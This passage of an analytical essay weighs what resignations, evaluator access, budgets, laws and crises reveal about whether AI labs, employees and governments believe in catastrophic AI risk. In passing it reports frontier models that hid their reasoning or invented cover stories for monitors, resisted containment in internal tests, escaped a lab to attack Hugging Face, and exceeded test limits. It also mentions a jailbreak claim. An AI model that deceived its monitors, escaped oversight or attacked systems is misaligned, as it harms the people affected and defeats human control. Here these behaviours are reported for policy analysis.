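Only the records would satisfy the other side. Opening them would do the host 12 units of harm, and the treaty is worth only 10 to it, so the host refuses even though it wants the treaty. A state that was more worried about AI and valued the treaty at 15 would accept. The refusal therefore shows that the host values the treaty at less than 12, perhaps because it isn't very worried or because it doesn't trust the other side to keep its word.

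Better technology would make a refusal easier to interpret. If a device could check the records and report only whether a run had broken the limit, the host's loss might fall from 12 units to 5. A state that still refused could no longer cite the need for secrecy as its reason.

Observers can badly misread a refusal to be inspected, as they did in Iraq, a case Coe and Vaynman discuss. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors searched the country for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq repeatedly obstructed them and stopped cooperating in 1998. American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. In January 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, so his fear of spies had been reasonable. American investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion of 2003 found no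 stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical weapons in 1991. They also thought Saddam had wanted Iran to believe he might still have some.

Labs have a milder form of the same excuse. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved may discuss an unreleased model, which they call by a codename. In March 2026, attackers still stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May they probed its systems but did not reach internal data, as METR (2026) disclosed that August. METR believes they got nothing sensitive but considered both incidents near misses. A lab that feared a careless rival would have good reason to worry about a leak, since leaked methods could help that rival catch up. This also makes Anthropic's redactions hard to interpret, because a company worried about catastrophic risk would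 remove much the same pages as one worried only about competition.

Protecting secrets is a better excuse for refusing some kinds of outside scrutiny than others. A lab may turn away embedded evaluators to guard valuable research, but a lab has much less to protect when it won't answer a questionnaire or let testers type questions into a model it is about to sell.

### Which offers are hardest to fake

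A lab that doubts the danger has a lot to lose by giving evaluators access, because they can find bad news, publish it without permission, and stop a release. The probabilities below are guesses and assume an observer who starts out 30% confident that a lab's leaders fear a catastrophe.

| What the lab offers | Probability if its leaders fear a catastrophe | Probability if they don't | The observer's 30% becomes |
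|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release, with private results | 0.8 | 0.6 | 36% |
| Embedded evaluators, with a veto over what they publish | 0.5 | 0.3 | 42% |
| Embedded evaluators who can publish, subject to redactions | 0.4 | 0.2 | 46% |
| Embedded evaluators who can publish their evidence and stop a release | 0.15 | 0.01 | 87% |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR belongs in the third row. Amodei presented it and the delay in November as parts of one plan, so the observer shouldn't simply multiply the evidence from the two.

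Letting outside evaluators delay releases separates the two kinds of lab because they disagree about how much it would reduce the risk. Suppose evaluators would delay one release in ten by six weeks, and each delay would cost $2 billion, as estimated earlier for Anthropic. The expected cost is $200 million per release. For a company with $1.5 trillion to lose, that is worth paying if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.013 percentage points. To accept, a company that put the risk at 25% would need to believe evaluators could remove just over 0.05% of that risk, while one that put it at 0.1% would need to believe they could remove about 13%.

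On these figures Amodei should be willing to give METR that power, but he hasn't. He may expect evaluators to stop more than one release in ten, or fear that a government would take over that power and abuse it. He may also think a rival without such evaluators would overtake Anthropic while it waited. A lab could meet some of these worries by limiting each stop to six weeks and requiring evaluators to publish their reasons. The contract would also have to prevent the lab from dismissing the evaluators when they used their power, or Gyges's objection would still apply.

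No frontier lab has made such an offer, but this is only weak evidence that their leaders doubt the danger. By the guesses in the table, 85% of worried labs wouldn't make one either, so the absence of an offer lowers the observer's estimate that a lab is worried only from 30% to 27%.

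## What employees do with their own jobs and money

Employees have much of the access that labs hesitate to give outside evaluators. They use new models months before the public does, and some take part in the arguments about whether to release them. A researcher who resigns also gives up her own salary and shares, whereas shareholders bear most of the cost when a chief executive delays a model.

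One employee sees only a small part of a large lab. Vendrov (2026) held a junior job at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, he says the company now has so many silos and secrets that he has very little idea what is happening in it overall.

### Three resignations

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the arrival of human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them for life from criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who didn't sign within sixty days could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he thought the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Alexander values them at $2 million.

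Kokotajlo could have signed, left quietly and kept the money, so his refusal to sign is better evidence of his beliefs than his resignation is. Someone merely tired of the job would probably have signed. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms that May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity (shares an employee has fully earned) and never would. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reports that he said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Kokotajlo may therefore have lost nothing, but how strong the evidence is depends on what he expected to lose when he refused.

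Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. His move is good evidence that he trusted Anthropic more than OpenAI, but it doesn't show that he thought frontier models were too dangerous to build. He may also have given up little, since he went from one well-paid job to another.

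Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after about three years researching how to train models there and at OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for four months. Its employees' shares begin to vest after six months, so he left with none, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Alexander thinks this probably cost him millions of dollars.

Someone leaving for ordinary reasons would probably have waited two more months. But leaving early also made Coxon more believable, as he pointed out: "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His announcement drew more than 115 million views. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, which made the loss from leaving early easier to bear.

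Coxon said that no single breakthrough made him resign, in a TIME interview reprinted by The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. He had concluded that progress was speeding up and that nobody had it under control. He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, though he feared that the race would force it to cut corners. His resignation is strong evidence of what he believes, but not evidence that Anthropic had already done something reckless.

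### How shares change the price of leaving

Axios notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had usually worked for years first, presumably long enough for their shares to vest. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, starting after six months. She leaves and publishes a warning that lowers the share price by 5%. (The figures are invented.)

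| When she leaves | Shares she gives up | Shares she keeps | What her warning costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 months | $4 million | None | Nothing |
| After 2 years | $2 million | $2 million | $100,000 |
| After 4 years | None | $4 million | $200,000 |

A new employee who quits gives up shares worth a lot of money, but loses no more money by speaking out. A long-serving employee can quit without giving up any shares, but has a financial reason to keep quiet until she has sold them.

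The amount of money employees give up by resigning also changes with the stock market. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion nine days later, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Unvested shares lost perhaps two-fifths of their value, so employees would forfeit less by resigning, even if their views about the danger had not changed.

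Many employees leave for reasons unrelated to danger. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind, moved to Anthropic in 2026, and Fortune (2026) inferred that he saw a better scientific opportunity there. Lists of departures can also mislead by including people who were fired. *OpenAI*, a blog post from May 2024, names seven safety researchers who had left the company within six months, but OpenAI had fired two of them, reportedly for leaking.

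### What silence can't show

If former employees could speak freely, their silence would be some evidence that they weren't alarmed. OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements removed most of that evidence. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* says that the company had stopped hundreds of former employees from criticising it. OpenAI later released some of them from the agreements, but few confirmed this in public, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether a silent former employee was content or still bound.

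Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements with some departing employees. A co-founder said in July 2024 that the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

### Why worried people stay

Two of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger began a post by saying Coxon was right, and in it gave his estimate of a more than one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

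The three had worked at the same company and reported similar fears, yet only one of them left. Their jobs may explain the difference. Suppose an alignment researcher and an engineer both put the risk of extinction at 25%. If the researcher thinks her work lowers that risk by 0.001 percentage points, which would save about 80,000 lives on average, she has a good reason to stay. If the engineer thinks his work makes models more capable and raises the risk by the same amount, he has an equally good reason to leave. A resignation from a team that builds stronger models is therefore better evidence of fear than one from a safety team, whose members have more reason to stay if they are frightened.

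Some people even join a lab because they fear what AI could do. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, went to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the principles that guide its models. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more and said that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He joined because he thought the world was better off with Anthropic than without it, and that his work there might help.

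These reasons are also convenient for people with large salaries, interesting work and friends at the office. Carlsmith accepted that owning shares might bias him, but decided to take them for the time being. Some staff reduce the conflict by promising their shares to charity. Vendrov remembers a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares, and saying that all the co-founders had done so. A pledge is evidence of generosity rather than fear of AI, and donors still have a reason to want the share price to rise, since they would have more to give away.

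Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", while OpenAI's staff had not fully taken it in. Kokotajlo, who has given talks to current employees of AI companies since he left, told Mills that they ask in internal discussions, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?"

Staff can also voice a worry without quitting. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures in July 2026, including 267 from people who withheld their names. These signers can't have signed for personal publicity, but they also avoided most of the risk of annoying an employer.

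### What staff said in the autumn of 2026

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 24 November about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, drawing on more than two dozen sources. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. The models had become hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problem was fixable. Others wanted to keep the strongest models inside the companies or stop training new ones. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

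OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. Six days later, it announced that it would hold back general releases of new frontier models, so its managers either shared the worry or felt they had to respond to it.

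Two dozen sources can't show how common the fear is among thousands of employees, especially since reporters hear most from people who want to talk. But anonymous sources get no fame from a leak and can lose their jobs over it, so they are less likely than an executive speaking in public to exaggerate for effect.

Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, has long doubted how intelligent language models are. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026), he says the issue is whether people can control the models, and calls "powerful" a rather vague word. He comes close to both doubting AI's power and fearing its danger, which is a rare combination.

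Anthropic's survey of its staff is much larger, but its questions are mostly about power. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared employees with American adults in general. The survey covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026).

| What staff said | Which belief it concerns |
|---|---|
| 91% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (39% of US adults do) | Power |
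| More than half think that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of the work they do now (5% of US workers do) | Power |
| Many doubt that the companies can safely release their newest models | Danger, though perhaps from hacking or weapons rather than extinction |
| Some want to stop training new models | Danger |
| Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10% | Danger |

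None of the survey's four key findings concerns catastrophe. Hubinger and someone who expected AI to cure cancer and harm nobody could have given the same answers about discoveries and work. The 91% therefore doesn't measure how many of Anthropic's staff are afraid.

### Who joins and who leaves

Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so they were worried before they saw anything secret. An invented example shows how much difference this kind of selection can make. Suppose 40% of AI researchers are seriously worried, roughly as in the surveys of independent researchers, and they are three times as likely as the others to join a safety-minded lab. In the first year, 10% of the worried employees and 5% of the others leave.

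| Group | Share who are seriously worried |
|---|---|
| AI researchers in general | 40% |
| People who join the lab | 67% |
| People who leave within a year | 80% |
| People who stay | 65% |

Nobody in this example learned anything alarming at work. To find out whether inside knowledge frightens people, an observer would have to survey the same employees about catastrophic risk before they join and again a year or two later.

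Marks's remark that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" has the same problem. Senior people may know more, but at Anthropic they also tend to have joined earlier, when the company hired mainly from the safety community. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and some prominent figures in that community have broken with the company. If worried people stop applying, its staff could seem calmer in a few years even if the danger has grown.

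A company of that size will also have some dramatic resignations whatever its staff know. Suppose each of 5,000 employees has a one in 1,000 chance per year of resigning publicly over safety if the company's secrets are alarming, and a one in 5,000 chance if they are not. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year is then 99% if the secrets are alarming and 63% if they are not. An observer who initially thought there was a 30% chance that the secrets were alarming should raise that estimate only to 40% after learning of at least one resignation. Learning of at least five in a year would raise it above 98% if the employees decided independently, but colleagues often leave together after the same quarrel.

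OpenAI lost people much faster than that in 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left within several months. So many departures in so short a time are hard to attribute to chance. These people already worked on the danger, so they had probably lost faith in OpenAI rather than discovered that AI was risky.

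### Pensions and bunkers

Some people who fear AI have stopped saving for retirement. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he puts nothing into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to last that long. Dan Hendrycks told the same magazine that he expects full automation before he could draw a pension, if people are still around.

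Hendrycks's answer shows why saving little for retirement is weak evidence of belief in danger. As in the interest-rate test, people who expect a boom also save less. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that when the survey's researchers put employees' answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median employee's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030. An employee who expected that much growth could save little for retirement even if she didn't fear extinction.

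A worried person may also keep saving for retirement. If an employer adds 50 cents to every dollar, saving is worthwhile, even ignoring investment returns, unless the chance of dying before retirement exceeds one in three. Someone who puts that chance at 25% should therefore pay into the pension like everyone else.

Shelters and emergency supplies are also weak evidence of what people believe about AI risk. In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land he could fly to in an emergency. But he named an engineered virus and nuclear war as possible disasters along with AI, and supplies such as gas masks would be little use against a superintelligence. They also cost a rich man almost nothing, and plenty of rich people with no interest in AI own them. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues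 in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing human-level AI. He apparently expected governments to fight over the technology, which suggests he believed in its power at least as much as in its danger.

### When staff speak for the company

Employees' beliefs help predict what the company does only if those employees make the decisions or can pressure the people who do. Hubinger's fears are a better guide to Anthropic's safety research, which he helps lead, than to its release dates. If Marks is right about senior staff, their concern matters more than the average employee's because they have more authority.

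Sometimes a company adopts its employees' view as its own stated belief. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI publicly supported *Pacing the Frontier* and said that the world might need to slow AI "at some point in the future". The statement committed OpenAI to very little.

Staff can also force a decision on a company. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he was back in charge within days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Many of these employees were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company surviving, so money may have mattered as much as loyalty.

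The employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* have not made a similar threat over safety. If several hundred researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic refused to train the next model until outside evaluators approved it, the company might have to delay the model even if its leaders saw no danger. The delay would be evidence of what the staff believed, but an observer who didn't know about the threat would wrongly attribute that belief to the leaders.

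## What governments' budgets, laws and crises show

At OpenAI in 2023, the staff forced the board to take Altman back within days. A government has many more people than a lab who can block or overrule each other, so its policies are an even poorer guide to what any one of them believes. In the summer of 2026, White House officials drafted an executive order to create a self-regulating body for the AI industry, like the one that polices American stockbrokers, but they failed to get President Trump's support, according to the Center for AI Safety. Signed orders alone would not have revealed that part of his staff wanted more oversight than he did.

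### Why a state is harder to read than a company

An American law normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. As a made-up example, suppose each of the three independently has a 60% chance of being seriously worried about a catastrophe, and a law passes if and only if all three are worried. There is then a 78% chance that no law passes. An observer who sees no law should lower their estimate of the chance that the president is worried only from 60% to 49%.

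China's leaders face no opposition in parliament and no independent courts, so a missing rule there is better evidence of what they want. But outsiders see much less of the debate that led to it.

Governments can keep both their worries and their preparations secret. In August 2026, the White House privately briefed AI companies on a framework for testing frontier models, and it does not plan to publish the details, according to the Center for AI Safety. A government that had rehearsed shutting down a rogue system would also have good reason not to describe the plan in public. A lack of visible preparation is therefore weaker evidence that a government doesn't believe in the risk than it would be for a company, though governments also use secrecy to hide that they have prepared nothing.

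### Budgets for safety and for promotion

The budgets below come from official documents of 2024 and 2025, so they show where governments stood before the incidents of 2026.

| Government | Money for AI safety | Money for building or using AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Up to $10 million, which Congress allowed for the institute now called CAISI in fiscal 2024 | $13.4 billion, the Pentagon's request for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 | About 1,300 to 1 |
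| Britain | About £66 million a year for the AI Security Institute | £2 billion over about four years, from the 2025 spending review | About 8 to 1 |
| European Union | €46.5 million to set up the AI Office in 2024 | About €1 billion a year from EU research and digital programmes | About 22 to 1 |
| China | No published figure | 60 billion yuan for a national AI investment fund, set up in January 2025 | Unknown |

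The ratios are not comparable because the American one counts military spending and the British one doesn't. If we replaced the Pentagon's request with the roughly $3 billion a year that civilian agencies spend on AI research, the American ratio would fall to about 300 to 1. The American ratio also leaves out safety research at other agencies and any classified testing. Part of the British institute's money may come out of the £2 billion. The EU's AI Office promotes AI as well as supervising it, and its €46.5 million was a starting budget rather than an annual one. The figures also omit what member states spend.

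Even with perfect data, the ratio of safety spending to spending on building AI would be weak evidence of what a government believes. Chips and data centres cost far more than people who test models, so a very worried government might still spend more on building AI than on testing it. A government can also improve its ratio by cutting its support for industry, without making anyone safer. A sudden change in safety spending would be better evidence. If a government learned something frightening in the summer of 2026, its safety budget should rise sharply afterwards, whatever the level was before.

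Britain's institute has several times the money that Congress gave the American one, even though Britain is a much smaller country with no independent frontier lab. This is hard to explain by Britain's commercial interests alone, although hosting the world's best-known testing institute brings prestige and some influence over American companies.

### Rules and emergency plans

| Government | What it says | Binding rules for frontier models | Emergency planning |
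|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Its 2025 action plan is titled *Winning the Race* | No general federal law, though some states have their own | The same plan calls for adding AI to the government's incident-response playbooks |
| Britain | In November 2026 it called for humans to keep control of AI | None | The 2023 national risk register treats AI as a chronic risk rather than a sudden emergency |
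| European Union | Its 2025 code of practice names loss of control as a systemic risk | Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce such risks | Developers must report serious incidents |
| China | Xi Jinping says AI must develop under human control | Public services need a security assessment before launch | The 2025 national emergency plan names AI safety among the risks to monitor |

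Britain has the widest gap between words and law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but after the party won the election, its ministers repeatedly put off the bill. Britain's call for human control in November 2026 required nothing of British companies, but a bill might have led American labs to launch their products in Britain late or not at all. A worried government might reasonably think that a law covering one medium-sized market would achieve little and that an international agreement should come first, but a government that mainly wanted investment would also have reason to make that argument.

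The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to look for systemic risks, reduce them and secure their models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. This is better evidence of concern than a speech. As with the licensing rules in CSET's examples, though, companies bear most of the burden, and most of them are American. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed delaying other parts of the act, after complaints that they were holding European companies back.

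### Two federal actions against Anthropic

In February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. Anthropic had refused to allow every lawful use of them by the government, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a split appeals panel let the designation stand, and Anthropic wants the full court to rehear the case.

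The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon believes AI is powerful, since it fought hard for the right to use a model without its maker's limits. It is weaker evidence that officials dismiss the danger. A general who feared autonomous weapons could still insist that elected leaders, rather than a software company, decide when to use them. Trump's later actions give this reading some support. In November he and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is close to one of the limits Anthropic wanted in its contract. Either the president's view had changed, or he had objected mainly to a company imposing the limit.

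The other action concerned a model already on sale. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 were now subject to export controls. An official said another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release.

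The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, according to Fortune (2026). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the use of export controls on AI models "unprecedented" and describes how the department later authorised release to particular trusted partners. The order lasted 18 days. The department ended it on 30 June, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

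The order showed that the American government can stop a frontier model within days under existing law, so it is now hard to believe officials who say they lack the means to restrain a lab. The government's fears are less clear, partly because it never published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which suggests a fear of foreign hackers. If the government had worried that the model might escape human control, it would have had as much reason to stop Americans from using it, but the order left them free to use it.

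The government also lost very little by issuing the order, because Anthropic and its customers bore most of the losses. If federal agencies had relied on Fable 5 and given it up themselves, the order would have been better evidence of how seriously officials took the danger.

### The president and Congress

Trump has justified refusing to slow AI down by dismissing the idea that it threatens humanity and by arguing that slowing down would help China catch up, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). In a September post quoted by Mills, he wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Someone who thought the danger was a hoax would not need the China argument, but might use it to persuade worried voters. A leader who was privately worried might dismiss the danger in public to avoid looking weak before a summit. Taken at face value,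 his statements fit disbelief better, since a leader who felt trapped in a dangerous race would have more reason to complain about being trapped than to deny the danger.

Some members of Congress are more worried. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Others wrote to Altman and Amodei demanding information, and Senator Bernie Sanders asked Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to pause development, according to the Center for AI Safety. In September 2025, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already introduced a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before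 deploying them, and companies that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

Introducing a bill demands almost nothing of a legislator, and only a few per cent of bills become law. A sponsor might introduce one for the attention even if they doubted the danger. Support from both parties makes these bills slightly better evidence, because each sponsor has to explain to their own party why they are working with the other. Votes for the bills would be stronger evidence, particularly from members whose districts depend on data centres.

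American states can act without Congress. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack and joined 14 others in asking the company to preserve its records, according to PBS. A subpoena is a more serious step than a letter because it compels a company to produce evidence. But a prosecutor who suspected only ordinary negligence could just as well issue one, so the subpoena doesn't show whether the attorney general fears human extinction.

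### What governments did after the attack on Hugging Face

Governments all learned much the same things about the attack on Hugging Face at the same time, so their reactions to it are easier to compare than their ordinary policies. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July 2026. OpenAI and outside investigators published the fullest accounts on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

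| Government | What happened in the next three months | Why it may not have been a response |
|---|---|---|
| United States | It briefed companies on voluntary tests of up to 30 days before release, proposed an alert system to China, and announced the White House Accord | The tests covered only hacking abilities, and officials had finished designing them within two weeks of the disclosure |
| Britain | Its AI Security Institute reported how models behaved in hacking tests, and an observatory it funds counted cases of lost control | Both bodies already did this kind of work |
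| European Union | The Commission's power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models was due to begin on 2 August | The date had been in the law since 2024 |
| China | It held its first AI dialogue with the Trump administration and agreed to a channel for reporting incidents | The two governments had agreed to hold talks in May |

Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, spoke about the attack at a security conference on 4 August. He wanted defenders to adopt AI quickly and did not want burdensome rules, according to The CyberWire (2026). In its June order, the administration had shut off a model over what foreigners might do with it, but it relied mainly on voluntary measures after agents escaped from an American lab and attacked another company. One reason may be that OpenAI had already paused some of its training, leaving less for the government to stop. But the contrast suggests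 that officials worried more about foreign misuse than about losing control of AI.

After human hackers hit more than 100 American water facilities in July, the administration started Project Watershed 250, a six-month programme to find and fix weaknesses at facilities in Texas, the Center for AI Safety reported. Protecting water systems would also help against a rogue model, but a government that had never thought about rogue models would do it anyway, so the programme doesn't show that the administration is worried about them.

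Britain mostly contributed information. The institute tested seven models and recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond what the tests allowed, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards. The government-funded Loss of Control Observatory counted more than 300 reported incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Some of that rise may have come from people reporting more after the attack was in the news. Paying people to look for these problems is modest evidence of real concern, since a government that wanted only investment would have little use for the findings.

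### The US–China incident channel

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026, before the attack, to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for the first meeting on the day that OpenAI disclosed the attack. China's commerce ministry later said that the meeting had taken place within the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

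The incident channel is more likely to have been a reaction. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Within five days, Trump and Xi had agreed to it. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the sentences the two governments published about it, which are nearly identical except that the American version uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

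Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents each side must report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without such rules, either side can decide that an embarrassing incident was too small to report. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit otherwise ended without a formal agreement on AI.

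A channel for AI incidents has a similar use to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The hotline was cheap, but both governments wanted it because they had come close to a war that neither wanted. If an American lab's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. Washington and Beijing therefore probably take accidents seriously. They could want the channel without believing that AI could kill everyone, because a misunderstanding between two nuclear powers would be bad enough.

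A government that doubted the danger could agree to such a channel about as easily as a lab's leaders could sign a public warning. With the probabilities from the earlier signature example, an observer who saw a 30% chance that a government fears a catastrophe would raise that to 41% after it agreed. The evidence would be much stronger if the government used the channel to report an incident that the other side could not have discovered.

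By November Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's summary of the agreement did not mention testing. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the commentator Gilad Abiri argued that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system. A shared requirement like this would restrict both countries' companies, so agreeing to it would be stronger evidence of what each government believes than agreeing to a telephone line.

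### China by the same standard

Chinese official documents describe the danger more plainly than American ones. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, warns that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. In April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that at the Washington summit Xi again said AI must develop under human control, while Trump dismissed the threat.

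The framework is not binding. China's binding rules, issued in 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a generative AI service to the public. China's 2024 standard for these assessments sorts the risks into five groups, which include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of people's rights. Loss of control is not one of the five. The 2023 rules also exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not have covered an accident like the one inside OpenAI.

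Lack of capacity is therefore a poor explanation for the missing tests. China already checks models before release, while the American government does so only when companies volunteer. Adding tests for help with biological weapons, or for attempts to escape, would cost little compared with building the review system. Leaders who were seriously afraid would probably have made those tests compulsory early, unless they thought Chinese models were still too weak to need them. That view was reasonable in 2024 but becomes less so as the models improve.

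Governments' financial plans and conduct suggest that they believe AI is powerful. The Center for AI Safety reported that China wants its stock and bond markets, worth about $28 trillion, to finance AI and chip companies. It also reported that, according to Taiwanese researchers, hackers working for the Chinese state mostly use DeepSeek's models, partly because those models seldom refuse malicious requests. If so, part of the Chinese state benefits from the weak safeguards that another part warns about. American agencies may well use AI for hacking too.

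China has less to lose than the United States by calling for international rules, because a country that is behind gains time whenever the leader slows down. Accepting limits in an area where China leads, such as releasing powerful models that anyone can download, would be stronger evidence that it fears catastrophic risk. But its calls may still be sincere, since a frightened government in second place would say the same things.

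Each side has reasons to read the other's worry as a trick. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race. Xinhua's article on the escaped models suggested that American companies might be advertising their products, though it also called for stronger global safety rules. In November, Bessent described American technological leadership as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to chips during the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Those restrictions would give a Chinese official good reason to doubt that America's main concern was shared safety.

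### Disbelief, rivalry or lack of capacity

A government that does little about catastrophic risk may doubt the danger, believe in it but care more about its rivals, or lack the means to act. The September summit helps to separate the first two explanations. Trump had three days with the leader of the only country close behind America. If he was worried but trapped in a race, the obvious request was for limits on both sides, but he asked for an alert system. He also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

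In the table below, an observer updates their probabilities after the June order and again after the summit. The probabilities are invented and concern the president rather than the whole government.

| Explanation | At the start | Chance of the June order | After the order | Chance of seeking no limits at the summit | After the summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He doubts the danger | 40% | 0.2 | 43% | 0.95 | 54% |
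| He believes in it, but rivalry matters more | 30% | 0.3 | 49% | 0.6 | 38% |
| He believes in it, but the government can't act | 30% | 0.05 | 8% | 0.75 | 8% |

The order nearly rules out lack of capacity as an explanation, at least for stopping a single model. The summit then makes disbelief the most likely explanation, but only by a small margin, since a worried president might have asked for limits in private or expected China to cheat. Capacity could still matter because stopping one company's product is easier than checking whether China has stopped training a model in secret, and a government that can't verify a deal has less reason to propose one.

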